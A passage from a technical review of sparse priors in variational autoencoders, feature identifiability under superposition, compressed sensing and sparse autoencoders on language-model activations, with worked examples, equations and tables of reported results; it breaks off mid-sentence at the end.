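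Fallah and Rozell (2022), in *Variational Sparse Coding with Learned Thresholding*, avoid the switch. They draw a Laplace sample with mean $\mu_j$ and scale $b_j$, set it to zero if it falls within a distance $\lambda$ of its mean, and otherwise move it towards the mean by $\lambda$. The result has exactly a spike-and-slab distribution, with

$$P(\text{off}) = 1 - e^{-\lambda/b_j}$$

and a Laplace slab of the original mean and scale. This works because the tail of a Laplace distribution beyond any threshold has the same shape as the whole tail.

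Fallah and Rozell found that the gradient of this thresholding step shrank the encoder's outputs until training became unstable or the latents collapsed. This is plausibly because a latent set to zero gets no gradient from the reconstruction loss, while the divergence term still pulls it towards the prior. They therefore use a straight-through estimator, which gives the decoder the thresholded code but passes the gradient back as if there were no threshold.

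In the formula above, the mean $\mu_j$ does not affect a latent's chance of being on, so with a fixed threshold the encoder can turn a latent on reliably only by making its value noisier. Suppose the prior has scale 1 and a threshold that leaves latents on 10% of the time. To be on 90% of the time, a latent needs a scale of about 22, which adds a penalty of at least 17.8 nats in Fallah and Rozell's objective. The three-output encoder makes the same change in activation probability with a penalty of 1.8 nats. Fallah and Rozell propose either having the encoder learn a separate threshold for each latent and input, or drawing several codes per input during training and keeping only the one with the best objective value, which increases the chance of including a code with the right latents on.

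### Collapsed switches and the wrong sparsity

Suppose turning a latent on improves the expected reconstruction term by $G$ nats and costs $K$ nats in the Gaussian part of the divergence. With the other latents held fixed, the best activation probability satisfies

$$\log\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} = \log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} + G - K.$$

At the start of training the decoder has not learned to use the latent, so $G$ is near zero and $\gamma$ stays near $\alpha$. If $\alpha = 0.01$, the latent is nonzero for about one input in a hundred, and the decoder has little chance to learn to use it. A latent that becomes useful early gets a high $\gamma$, which gives the decoder many more inputs to learn from. Tonolini and colleagues describe the resulting collapse, in which a few latents hold most of the information and the others are zero for almost every input.

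This failure also affects the axes. If a latent is on for every input, only the Gaussian slab of its prior applies. Several such latents behave like those of an ordinary Gaussian VAE, and the sparse prior no longer prevents them from rotating into one another.

Tonolini and colleagues remedy this with a warm-up phase. They first fix the slab at mean 0 and variance 1 for every input. The code can then carry information only through which latents are on, so different inputs have to activate different latents. As training continues, they gradually free the means and variances.

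A prior activation probability that does not match the data causes a different problem. For one feature of strength 1, measured with noise variance 0.25, and an encoder that computes the exact posterior, the table shows how large a measurement must be before the latent is more likely on than off.

| Prior activation probability | Measurement needed | Share of true activations detected | False detections when the feature is absent |
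|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 53% | 16% |
| 0.1 | 1.37 | 22% | 0.6% |
| 0.01 | 1.84 | 10% | 0.02% |

If the feature is present half the time, the model misses 90% of its appearances with a prior of 0.01, compared with 47% with the correct prior of 0.5. The difference is smaller with cleaner data. At a noise variance of 0.0025, the model misses 15% with the prior of 0.01 and 10% with the correct one.

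Solomon, Leburu and Chung (2026), in *Variational Sparse Paired Autoencoders (vsPAIR) for Inverse Problems and Uncertainty Quantification*, learn the prior activation probability during training because they see no obvious way to choose it by hand. But a single learned probability for all latents would still be wrong if some features are common and others rare.

### Recovery of known features

In the most direct test, Tonolini and colleagues drew 60,000 cartoon faces in which a mouth, eyes, a hat and a bow tie each appear with probability 0.5. Three to six continuous variables control how each attribute looks, 18 in total. They trained a β-VAE and their own model with 18 latents and again with 60, always using $\alpha = 0.01$. They then computed the correlation between every latent and every true variable on 20,000 new images.

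With 18 latents, both models recovered some of the structure, and the sparse model separated the attributes more clearly. With 60 latents, the β-VAE spread the variables over many of them, while the sparse model used only 20, in groups that each responded mainly to one attribute. Since $\alpha$ was far below the true rate of 0.5, the clean images probably helped, as in the low-noise calculation above.

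This is good evidence that the sparse model separated the hat from the mouth, but not that it separated the variables within the hat. All the variables of an attribute appear and disappear together. If we rotate the hat's latents among themselves, they are still all zero when the hat is absent, and their Gaussian slab is unchanged when the hat is present. The prior therefore fixes which group of latents describes the hat but not the axes within the group. The plotted correlation scale is marked only up to 0.6, which suggests that few latents closely matched a single variable.

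Mathieu and colleagues also measured alignment with known features. Besides the unequal-variance Gaussian priors discussed earlier, they tried a product of Student-t distributions, which have heavier tails than a Gaussian, on the dSprites images. Heavier tails improved the average disentanglement score but made reconstruction slightly worse. With very heavy tails, the score dropped back but stayed above the score with a Gaussian prior. The scores again varied widely between networks.

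It is unclear why this worked, because the true factors in dSprites are uniform, and a linear model with a heavy-tailed prior recovers the wrong axes for uniform features. A nonlinear decoder can reshape each factor into a heavy-tailed latent, which may explain the difference. The improvement does not show that the prior matched the distribution of the features.

### Evidence of sparsity only

In a separate experiment on Fashion-MNIST clothing images, Mathieu and colleagues used a spike-and-slab prior with a narrow Gaussian spike of variance 0.05 and weight 0.8. They measured sparsity with the Hoyer measure, which is 0 for a code whose entries are all equally large and 1 for a code with a single nonzero entry. The sparse prior gave much sparser codes than a Gaussian one only when they added a penalty to the ordinary objective to push the overall distribution of codes towards the prior, so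 choosing a sparse prior does not guarantee sparse codes.

The Hoyer measure does not measure whether latents match true features. A model could give each type of clothing its own set of latents and score well without isolating sleeve length or any other property. Mathieu and colleagues also picked latents with large values for a given item of clothing and varied them one at a time. Varying some of them changed the gap between trouser legs or the width of a collar, but the team judged these effects by eye.

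Fallah and Rozell compared priors on 80,000 natural-image patches, using a linear decoder and 256 latents for each 256-pixel patch. They set the sparse methods so that about 10% of latents were active. The table shows their results with 20 sampled codes per input. The sparse-coding loss combines squared error with a penalty on the absolute values of the code. The dependence column estimates how much information the latents share, and the likelihood loss comes from a tighter bound than the ELBO. Lower is better in every column.

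| Method | Sparse-coding loss | Dependence between latents | Likelihood loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative sparse coding, no encoder | 101 | 88 | – |
| Gaussian prior | 1,350 | 736 | 0.216 |
| Laplace prior | 579 | 534 | 0.222 |
| Spike-and-slab, smoothed switch | 239 | 196 | 0.212 |
| Thresholded Laplace, fixed threshold | 194 | 191 | 1.13 |
| Thresholded Laplace, learned threshold | 211 | 233 | 1.12 |

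The ranking depends heavily on the measure. The thresholded models come closest to iterative sparse coding on the sparse-coding loss, which rewards sparsity, but they have by far the worst likelihood loss. A Gaussian prior does slightly better on likelihood than a Laplace prior. Learning the threshold made the sparse-coding loss worse because the encoder turned on more latents.

The decoder's columns give some indirect evidence about the axes. They looked like small edges in iterative sparse coding and in the spike-and-slab and thresholded models. With a plain Laplace prior, only a few did, and most resembled noise. In a linear model with no more latents than pixels, a Laplace prior should fix the axes if the features are independent and non-Gaussian. The failure is therefore more likely due to training than to non-identifiability, although natural image features may not be independent.

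On photographs of faces, researchers have judged the latents by eye. Tonolini and colleagues trained their model on 100,000 CelebA images and showed latents that changed the lighting, the smile or the fringe. Fallah and Rozell compared pictures of what each latent encodes, and found that those from sparse priors looked more like facial attributes. Manring and Huang, whose theorem guarantees recovery of Laplace sources for smooth decoders, report that their VAE found several interpretable latents on the same data. These results show that a latent controls something recognisable in one decoder, but they don't distinguish sparse priors from Gaussian ones very well. β-VAEs with Gaussian priors also produce recognisable latents, and the best latents in Fallah and Rozell's Gaussian model were recognisable too.

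Patterns of activation are another common form of evidence. Tonolini and colleagues found that similar clothes, such as T-shirts and shirts, activate mostly the same latents. Sangari Abiz and colleagues object that nothing in the model makes images of one class use the same latents, and they add a penalty on differences in activation probability within a class. The penalty needs class labels, and it discourages the model from representing a feature that only some members of a class have, such as a collar on half the dresses.

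### Sparsity in the decoder

A feature can be active in every data point and still affect only a few observed variables. How much a film is aimed at children varies across all of a viewer's ratings history, for example, but a given film belongs to only a few genres. Moran, Sridhar and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiable Deep Generative Models via Sparse Decoding*, use this kind of sparsity. Their sparse VAE keeps Gaussian latents, which may be correlated, and gives each observed variable $x_j$ its own mask $w_j$ over the latents:

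$$x_j = f_j(w_j \odot z) + \varepsilon_j.$$

If the mask entry $w_{jk}$ is zero, latent $k$ cannot affect $x_j$. Each entry has a spike-and-slab lasso prior, a mixture of a very narrow and a broad Laplace distribution, which pushes most entries close to zero.

Masks help because their prior penalises the extra dependencies that a rotation can add. For example, a model might have two independent Gaussian latents and four observed variables, with a different pair of variables depending on each latent. Rotating the latents by 45 degrees leaves the distribution of the data unchanged but makes every observed variable depend on both latents, so the masks need eight nonzero entries instead of four.

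Moran and colleagues' identifiability theorem requires every latent to have at least two "anchor features", which are observed variables that depend only on that latent and do so in the same way. If the anchors are known, the latents are identifiable up to order and a separate invertible rescaling of each. A second theorem shows that, under further conditions, the covariance of the data reveals which variables are anchors. One condition is that each latent's variance exceeds its covariance with any other latent. If every article about sport also discussed politics, the anchor words for the two topics would be equally correlated with each other, and the topics could not be told apart.

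One test of the sparse VAE used seven observed variables generated from two latents, such as $z_1$, $2z_1$, $4z_2$ and $7z_1z_2$. The anchors differ by constant factors, so the theorem's equal-dependence condition holds only after rescaling the data. The sparse VAE started with five latents, removed three and recovered the two true ones. Over 25 data sets per setting, it scored higher on disentanglement than an ordinary VAE at every correlation tested between the latents, although its score declined once the correlation exceeded 0.4.

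Tonolini and colleagues' model did worse than both on these data. Moran and colleagues attribute this to the true latents, which are Gaussian and always active. This result is the clearest example here of a sparse prior on latents failing because the features are not sparse.

The table shows the negative log-likelihood on held-out data, where lower is better. MovieLens contains film ratings, and PeerRead contains word counts from paper abstracts.

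| Model | MovieLens | PeerRead |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse VAE (sparse decoder) | 170.9 | 245.0 |
| Ordinary VAE | 175.9 | 252.6 |
| Spike-and-slab latents | 192.2 | 252.9 |

On film ratings, the masks also grouped recognisable genres, such as animated children's films. But non-negative matrix factorisation, a simpler method, found interpretable topics too, so the genres are weak evidence for this model. The sparse VAE requires each observed variable to mean the same thing in every data point. Genes and films meet this requirement, but pixels don't, because the same pixel can show a mouth in one photograph and not in another. Training is also slower because the decoder runs once for every observed variable.

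*DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to models without a decoder. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns by predicting the code of one observation, such as the next frame of a video, from the code of another. A variant called LeJEPA also pushes the codes towards an isotropic Gaussian. If the true latents are Gaussian and change over time in a particular way, the best solution recovers them up to a rotation, which no further criterion based on the distribution of the codes can remove.

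DSReg instead uses information about which observed variables each latent affects. It searches for the rotation $R$ of the code that minimises the number of nonzero entries in $\partial x/\partial \tilde z$, the matrix of derivatives with respect to the rotated code $\tilde z = R\,h(z)$. Mixing two latents makes each affect every observed variable that either affected before. Zheng and colleagues prove that the minimum recovers the true latents up to signed permutation if no two latents affect exactly the same set of observed variables. These sets may overlap, and one may contain another, so the condition is weaker than several earlier sparsity conditions.

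The theorem also requires a condition that rules out cancellations, which excludes most linear decoders. Suppose $x_1 = z_1$ and $x_2 = z_1 + z_2$. The derivative matrix has three nonzero entries. After a 45-degree rotation, $x_2$ depends on only one latent and $x_1$ on both, so the matrix still has three nonzero entries and DSReg cannot distinguish the two sets of latents. If $x_2 = z_1^2 + \sin z_2$ instead, its two derivatives vary in different ways, so no rotation can cancel them everywhere, and the true latents give the fewest nonzero entries.

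Zheng and colleagues report better recovery of individual latents on synthetic data and learned visual encoders, with no loss in prediction. Because their method works on a finished representation, it could in principle be applied to a Gaussian VAE that has recovered the true latents up to a rotation. The prior could then stay Gaussian, and sparsity would be assumed in which observed variables the features affect rather than in how often the features occur.

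## Can more features than dimensions be recovered?

Sparsity can make it possible to recover more features than dimensions, but recovering the features' directions is a separate problem from recovering their values. In the superposition model $h = \sum_i f_i w_i$, the directions $w_i$ are the same for every input, so evidence about them accumulates over the whole data set. The values $f_i$ change from input to input, and each input provides only $m$ numbers from which to infer $d > m$ values. Wang and Seigal (2024), in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, note that when there are more sources than observations, one cannot recover the sources by inverting the mixing matrix, but may still recover the matrix itself.

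### Identifying the directions

The linear ICA theorem for sparse priors assumed no more features than dimensions. *Identifiability, separability, and uniqueness of linear ICA models* (Eriksson and Koivunen, 2004) extended such results to a wider class of mixing models, with no limit on the number of features. If the features are independent and none is Gaussian, the data determine their directions, up to order and scale, exactly when no two directions are parallel. Even a hundred directions in a plane could therefore be identified.

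Identifiable directions can still be hard to find. Take three independent features in a plane, with unit directions 120 degrees apart:

$$w_1 = (1, 0), \qquad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

If all three features have the same Laplace distribution, the data have the same variance in every direction, so PCA finds no preferred axes. The data also have the same excess kurtosis in every direction, so an algorithm that uses only second and fourth moments cannot find the features, however much data it has. The sixth-order statistics differ by about 20% between the best and worst directions, but estimating them accurately takes a lot of data. If the features are non-negative, as SAE latents are, skewness is enough to identify the directions.

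Some algorithms also limit the number of features. *Overcomplete Independent Component Analysis via SDP* (2019) describes a method that requires the matrices $w_i w_i^\top$ to be linearly independent, so it can recover at most $m(m+1)/2$ features, which is three in two dimensions and 2,080 in 64.

The directions of the non-Gaussian features are unique even when the data also contain Gaussian components, such as noise, provided no two directions are parallel. Wang and Seigal use this result in their proof. Two Gaussian features can still mix with each other, as they can when there are at least as many dimensions as features, so their directions are not unique.

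If only one feature is Gaussian, the answer depends on the directions. Wang and Seigal give an example in a plane with directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$. If the third feature is Gaussian, a model with $(1,2)$ in place of $(1,1)$ can produce the same data, because changes in the other features' distributions can compensate. This requires one of the other features to contain a Gaussian component. Laplace features and spike-and-slab features with exact zeros contain none, so in a noiseless model the data determine the direction of a single Gaussian feature among them. Wang and Seigal also prove that, for almost all choices of directions, the data determine the matrix with one Gaussian feature if there are at most $m(m-1)/2$ features in $m$ dimensions, or 2,016 features in 64 dimensions.

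### Uniqueness without independence

Another approach, sparse coding, replaces the independence assumption with a limit on how many features are active at once. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, assume that at most $k$ features are active in any input and that two different such codes never produce the same activation vector. The second assumption, called the spark condition, is equivalent to requiring that every set of $2k$ directions be linearly independent, so there must be at least $2k$ dimensions.

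The argument is simplest for $k = 1$, where each data point lies on the line of one feature. Any other dictionary that explains the data with one active latent at a time must contain a direction along each of those lines, so it is the same dictionary up to order and scale. For larger $k$, the points from each combination of features span a subspace. If there are enough points, any other dictionary must reproduce these subspaces, and their intersections determine the individual directions. For example, when $k = 2$, the plane of features 1 and 2 meets the plane of features 1 and 3 along the line of feature 1.

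Hillar and Sommer prove that $k+1$ random samples from each combination of $k$ active features are enough, with probability one. For $d$ features, the total is $(k+1)\binom{d}{k}$, which is 2,240 for 16 features with three active, but about $3.7 \times 10^{15}$ for 256 features with eight active. A learner may need far fewer. The theorem also assumes exact zeros, no noise and a learner that finds a perfect sparse code. The features don't have to be independent, but the samples must include every combination, and some combinations may never occur if the features are strongly correlated.

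### Recovering the values

Suppose that we know the directions and only need to recover the code for a given input. Compressed sensing studies this problem. The spark condition ensures that the sparsest code is unique, but searching through all combinations of features is usually too slow. The standard alternative, basis pursuit, minimises the sum of absolute values:

$$\min_f \|f\|_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i f_i w_i = h.$$

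In the three-direction example, $w_1 + w_2 + w_3 = 0$, so we can add the same number to all three features without changing $h$. Basis pursuit subtracts the median of the true values from each of them. If only one feature is active, the median is zero and basis pursuit returns the true code. If the true code is $(1, 1, 0)$, the median is 1 and the result is $(0, 0, -1)$, which produces the same $h$ with half the penalty. Basis pursuit is therefore guaranteed to recover the values when one feature is active, but not when two are.

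If we require non-negative values, the method subtracts the smallest value instead of the median, so it also recovers $(1, 1, 0)$. It still fails when all three features are active. Shi and colleagues note that no decoder can distinguish $(1, 1, 1)$ from $(0, 0, 0)$ here, since both give $h = 0$.

For larger problems, the usual sufficient condition is the restricted isometry property. It requires the matrix $W$ of directions to approximately preserve the length of every sparse code:

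$$(1-\delta)\|f\|^2 \le \|Wf\|^2 \le (1+\delta)\|f\|^2.$$

The smallest $\delta$ for which this holds for all codes with at most $2k$ active features is called $\delta_{2k}$. According to *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026), recovery is guaranteed, and stable under small amounts of noise, if $\delta_{2k} < \sqrt2 - 1$, or about 0.41. Suitable random directions meet such conditions with about $Ck\log(d/k)$ dimensions, for some constant $C$. The condition is stricter than necessary, since basis pursuit recovers every code with one active feature in the three-direction example, where $\delta_2 = 0.5$.

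A single linear readout needs more dimensions because it also picks up interference from other active features. If it has to work for every combination of $k$ features, the number of dimensions must grow almost as $k^2$. Vompa shows that a number proportional to $k\log d$ is enough if the directions are random and the readout only has to work with high probability for any given combination. For example, with eight of a million features active, no noise, and coefficients of at most 1, his bound is about 1,220 dimensions for reading the features to within 0.5 with a 1% chance of failure. For 256 features the bound is still about 690, so it does not guarantee this accuracy in 64 dimensions.

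### Mode and mean

A VAE assigns probabilities to all the codes that could explain an input. Suppose the first of the three features is active with strength $s$ and the others are absent, so $h = s\,w_1$. As the noise vanishes, the possible codes form a line:

$$f(t) = (s + t,\ t,\ t).$$

The prior determines how posterior probability is distributed along this line. A standard Gaussian prior gives a density proportional to $\exp(-\tfrac12\|f(t)\|^2)$. The squared length is $3(t + s/3)^2$ plus a constant, so the density is Gaussian in $t$ and centred at $-s/3$. The posterior mean is therefore $(2s/3, -s/3, -s/3)$, which is the true code with the average of its coordinates subtracted from each one.

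With a unit-scale Laplace prior, the density is proportional to

$$\exp\big(-|s+t| - 2|t|\big).$$

It peaks at $t = 0$, so the most probable code, or posterior mode, is the correct $(s, 0, 0)$. But the density is not symmetric around its peak. If $t$ increases from zero, all three absolute values grow and the exponent falls at a rate of 3. If $t$ decreases, the first value shrinks while the other two grow, so the exponent falls at a rate of only 1. Most of the probability therefore lies at negative $t$. Integrating the three exponential pieces separately gives

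$$\mathbb{E}[t] = -\frac{4 - (4 + 3s)e^{-s}}{6 - 3e^{-s}},$$

which is −0.29 for $s = 1$ and −0.65 for $s = 5$.

| Prior | Posterior mean, strength 1 | Posterior mean, strength 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | (0.67, −0.33, −0.33) | (3.33, −1.67, −1.67) |
| Laplace | (0.71, −0.29, −0.29) | (4.35, −0.65, −0.65) |
| Spike-and-slab with exact zeros | (1, 0, 0) in the limit | (5, 0, 0) in the limit |

The Laplace posterior mean is not sparse. When the first feature has strength 1, the mean is almost as spread out as the Gaussian posterior mean. As the first feature grows stronger, the mean values of the two absent features level off at −0.67 instead of approaching zero. Reading the exact posterior mean as a list of feature values would therefore give three active features for an input that contains one.

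With a spike-and-slab prior, we compare the possible sets of active features, called supports. Let the slab be a standard normal distribution, the noise standard deviation be $\sigma$, and $h = w_1$. If only feature 1 is active, the prior places all its probability on the line through $w_1$, and noise widens this line to about $\sigma$. The density of $h$ is then about $0.097/\sigma$, which grows without limit as the noise shrinks. If two or three features are active, their combinations cover the whole plane, and the density stays finite:

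| Active features | Density of $h = w_1$ at low noise |
|---|---|
| 1 | $0.097/\sigma$ |
| 1 and 2, or 1 and 3 | 0.11 each |
| 2 and 3 | 0.068 |
| All three | 0.076 |

Supports that can produce $h$ only if the noise accounts for part of it, such as feature 2 alone, have negligible density. If each feature is active 10% of the time, the odds for feature 1 alone are about $2.9/\sigma$, or 29 to 1 at $\sigma = 0.1$ and 290 to 1 at $\sigma = 0.01$, so the posterior mean approaches $(1, 0, 0)$. At strength 5, the odds at $\sigma = 0.1$ fall to about 13 to 1 because a Gaussian slab assigns higher density to three moderate values than to one large value, but they still grow without limit as the noise shrinks.

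This argument holds only if inactive features are exactly zero. With a narrow Gaussian spike, the odds stop growing once the noise is smaller than the width of the spike. The argument also requires a single best support. If two features have nearly parallel directions and the noise is larger than the distance between them, an input may fit either equally well, and the posterior mean then assigns half the value to each.

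### L1 sparse coding finds the mode

With Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ and a Laplace prior of scale $b$, maximising the posterior density means minimising

$$\Big\|h - \sum_i f_i w_i\Big\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i |f_i|, \qquad \lambda = \frac{2\sigma^2}{b}.$$

This is L1-penalised sparse coding, and an SAE with an L1 penalty minimises the same kind of loss. Such an SAE therefore approximates a posterior mode, so a latent that is exactly zero can still have a nonzero posterior mean. Because SAE latents are non-negative, the matching prior is an exponential distribution, the positive half of a Laplace distribution.

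The penalty also shrinks the values. In the example with $h = w_1$, the best code is $(1 - \lambda/2,\ 0,\ 0)$, which has the right support but underestimates the active feature.

### What a one-layer encoder can miss

Amortised inference uses one trained encoder for all inputs instead of searching for each input's best code. The amortisation gap is the loss from using the encoder's codes instead of the best ones. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes an SAE in these terms and notes that the gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough and trained well enough to return the best code for every activation.

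Two non-negative features are enough to show the problem. Suppose the true code is $(1, 0.4, 0)$. An encoder that reads along each direction and then applies a ReLU computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h) = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.8,\ -0.1,\ -0.7) = (0.8,\ 0,\ 0).$$

Interference from the first feature hides the second. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira et al., 2025) uses this kind of encoder, whose weights are the transpose of the decoder's. Separate encoder weights would be more flexible, but no one-layer ReLU encoder can recover every pair of features exactly. $f_1$ is one linear function of $h$ when features 1 and 2 are active, and a different one when features 1 and 3 are active. The correct value is the larger of these two functions, or zero if both are negative, but a single ReLU can use only one linear function.

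*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves more generally that an SAE whose encoder is a linear map followed by a nonlinearity must have an amortisation gap, even in a setting where compressed sensing can recover the codes uniquely up to sign flips. The activations contain the information, but the encoder does not do enough computation to extract it.

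Iterative methods can correct the mistake. Subtracting the reconstruction of the first estimate, $(0.8, 0, 0)$, leaves the residual $0.2w_1 + 0.4w_2$. The inner product of this residual with $w_2$ is 0.3, which reveals the missing feature. The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA) repeats such corrections and sets small values to zero after each one. Vompa compares a ReLU SAE encoder to a learned version of ISTA that stops before any refinement, and proposes an SAE that adds several learned corrections.

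More encoder computation helps recover the features only if the dictionary's directions are correct. Otherwise, a better search improves the code but still expresses the data in terms of the wrong features.

### What a diagonal posterior loses

When there are more features than dimensions, the latents are often correlated in the posterior. In the three-direction example with a Gaussian prior, all the possible codes lie along $(s+t, t, t)$, so at low noise the three latents are almost perfectly correlated. At $\sigma = 0.1$, each has a posterior standard deviation of 0.58. A diagonal encoder cannot represent this correlation. If it varied the latents independently by that much, most sampled codes would reconstruct the input badly, so it learns a standard deviation of about 0.10, which greatly understates the uncertainty in latents that the input leaves largely undetermined.

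The ELBO is then about 1.9 nats below the log-likelihood, and this gap grows roughly as $\log(1/\sigma)$. Two perpendicular latents can give exactly the same Gaussian data distribution with no gap, so a VAE with a diagonal encoder gets a higher ELBO by using two latents and letting the third collapse. If the true features in this example are Laplace, the data could identify the overcomplete representation, but the ELBO still favors two latents once the noise is small enough, because their loss in likelihood stays bounded while the gap for three latents keeps growing.

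With a Laplace prior and the true decoder held fixed, the diagonal encoder's output looks more like the true code than the exact posterior mean does, because it leaves out most of the uncertainty. The encoder's narrow distribution can cover only a small part of the line, and it fits best near the mode. At $\sigma = 0.1$ and strength 1, a diagonal Gaussian encoder has a mean of about $(0.93, -0.07, -0.07)$, which is much sparser than the exact posterior mean.

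A spike-and-slab encoder with independent switches has no such gap when one support clearly explains the input. But when two nearly parallel features are equally plausible, only one or the other is active under the exact posterior. If each switch were independently on half the time, half the sampled codes would contain both features or neither. Picking one feature and ignoring the other lowers the ELBO less, by $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats.

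### A test with 16 features in eight dimensions

In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) study a classifier whose labels depend on sparse features $z$ only through a compressed version $A^*z$, where $A^*$ has fewer rows than columns. They prove that an optimal network with enough dimensions learns a representation $Az$, plus possibly a part that does not affect its output. They also prove that $A$ has the same null space as $A^*$, so the two matrices lose the same information. If $A^*$ satisfies the spark condition, so does $A$, and the sparse features can be recovered from the representation even if no neuron corresponds to a single feature.

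In Zhou and Klindt's experiment, 16 non-negative features determined the probabilities of 64 classes through eight dimensions. One, two or three features were active in each example, with exponentially distributed strengths. They trained a linear encoder and then tried to recover the features in three ways, repeating each experiment with ten random seeds.

| Recovery method | What it used | Result |
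|---|---|---|
| Sparse regression (Lasso) | The known encoder matrix | Near-perfect $R^2$ at every sparsity level |
| Ordinary linear regression | True features for training | $R^2$ of about 0.5 |
| Dictionary learning | The activations only | MCC of about 0.86 with one active feature, clearly lower with two or three |

The first two rows agree with compressed sensing. A linear map from eight dimensions can recover only about half the variance of 16 equally important features, while sparse regression can recover nearly all of it. The last row is closest to what an SAE has to do, since an SAE must also learn the directions.

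The MCC drops even though the features are identifiable in principle. With one active feature, every activation lies on one of 16 lines, so rescaling to unit length would leave only 16 distinct points. Simple clustering could find all the directions, yet dictionary learning scored only 0.86. With three active features, the uniqueness theorem still applies to almost every matrix of this size, because it requires only six dimensions. The drop is more likely to come from the algorithm's local optima or its penalty. Zhou and Klindt treat the condition $2k \le 8$ as if it also guaranteed recovery by an L1 penalty, but that is a stronger property, which the condition does not establish.

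The experiment is a limited model of a deep network because its encoder was linear and received the true features directly, without the unknown nonlinear mixing that the theory allows. The theorem also requires the representation to have at least as many dimensions as the labels depend on. Zhou and Klindt prove that with fewer dimensions the best encoder is generally nonlinear, and in experiments with eight relevant dimensions, nonlinear encoders fit better than linear ones when the representation had only two, four or six. This second theorem assumes that the features' distribution fills a region of the full space, so it does not cover features with exact zeros. It still raises the possibility that a network with too few dimensions stores features in a form that no linear dictionary can describe.

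### Correlated and dense features

The overcomplete ICA theorem assumes independence, and so does a Laplace prior with separate latents. But features in language are often correlated. For instance, "dog" implies "animal", so the "dog" feature never appears without the "animal" feature. Suppose the two have perpendicular unit directions and strength 1. When both are active, the true code has an L1 penalty of 2. A dictionary with one direction for "animal" and another for the combination reconstructs these inputs equally well using only the second latent, with value 1.41. The wrong dictionary therefore gives a sparser code with a lower penalty.

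Independence normally prevents this merging. If the specific feature also appears alone, the merged dictionary must subtract "animal" from the combination to represent it, which raises the penalty from 1 to 2.41. With signed codes, the true dictionary has the lower average penalty if the specific feature appears alone at least 29% of the time it is active. An SAE's latents are non-negative, so the merged dictionary could not represent the specific feature alone.

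*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) tested recovery with 256 non-negative features in 64 dimensions. Each ordinary feature was active in one input in 32, so an input had eight active features on average when none were nested. The share of features in nested pairs like "animal" and "dog" ranged from none to all. None of the 200 SAEs recovered the full dictionary or, by Plascencia's criterion, merged a pair. They reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but their codes were 10 to 28 times too dense. For a typical feature, the closest learned direction had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to 0.7, below the recovery threshold of 0.95. Another 3,300 SAEs trained with a more common optimiser gave the same result, although a third of them had too few latents to recover every feature.

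Nesting cannot be the main cause, because recovery also failed when all the features were independent. In that case Eriksson and Koivunen's theorem applies, so unlimited data would determine the directions. Interference in the encoder is one plausible reason. Even if a one-layer encoder read along the true directions, an inactive feature's reading would have a standard deviation of about 0.54, while active features have strengths between 1 and 2. About eight inactive features would exceed a threshold of 1, as many as are truly active. A trained encoder might reduce this interference, and Plascencia leaves open whether the cause is amortisation, limited data or the path of training.

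Doubling the training time did not help, but doubling the number of latents raised the share of matched features from 0.1% to 3.6% in one setting. The experiment used only one set of true directions and the plain L1 design, so other kinds of SAE may do better. It also made nested features both rarer and correlated, so the effect of correlation is hard to isolate.

Correlation can also affect the directions a network learns. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which may have similar directions because they usually occur together. The overlap strengthens both readings in ordinary text but makes an unusual combination such as "Christmas in July" harder to read correctly.

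Dense features violate the sparsity assumption. If the true code in the three-direction example is $(1, 1, 0.5)$, basis pursuit subtracts the median and returns $(0, 0, -0.5)$. This reconstructs the activation exactly, but it sets the two strongest features to zero and gives the weakest the wrong sign. If the features are independent and non-Gaussian, their directions are still identifiable from many such inputs, but their values are not, because adding the same amount to all three leaves the activation unchanged.

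## What happens on language-model activations?

Researchers have trained variational autoencoders on language-model activations, but with Gaussian priors. Apparently no one has published a test of a VAE with a Laplace or spike-and-slab prior on such data. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers cannot compute an MCC against them. The existing studies report how well a model reconstructs the activations and how many latents it uses, but neither measures whether a latent is a feature.

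### A sparse autoencoder with sampled latents

A variational sparse autoencoder (vSAE) gives each latent a mean and a variance, samples the code, and adds a KL term to the loss. Baker, Li and colleagues (2025) expected this to push features apart and make them easier to interpret. They found that the vSAE performed worse and did not improve interpretability.

Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, then examined the construction piece by piece. It uses noise to limit how much information a latent can carry. If a latent's mean has variance $v$ across tokens and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the latent carries at most about $\tfrac12\log(1 + v/\sigma^2)$ nats. Noise should first obscure the distinction between two nearly identical latents, so the dictionary should move towards more general features.

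The experiment used the 512 numbers that represent each token at layer 0 of GELU-1L, a language model with a single transformer layer. The SAE was a Top-K SAE with 2,048 latents. It keeps the $k$ largest latents for each token and sets the rest to zero, instead of penalizing absolute values. Here $k$ was 256, which is not very sparse. The spark condition for unique codes requires at least $2k$ dimensions, or 512, so this setup has exactly the minimum.

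In the vSAE, the encoder outputs a mean and a variance for every latent, and training adds noise before Top-K picks the 256 entries with the largest magnitude. The loss is the sum of the squared reconstruction error, β times the divergence from a standard normal prior, and a term that revives unused latents.

Baker and Li trained most configurations 13 times with different seeds and compared configurations with a permutation test. This test pools the 26 scores, splits them at random into two groups many times, and counts how often the random groups differ as much as the real ones. Thirteen runs per configuration is the fewest that lets this test reach a significance of five standard deviations. Scores varied so little between seeds that even tiny differences between configurations were highly significant, so the size of a difference matters more here than its significance.

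### With fixed variance, the prior becomes an L2 penalty

Public implementations of the vSAE fix every variance at 1 and do not sample. The divergence then reduces to

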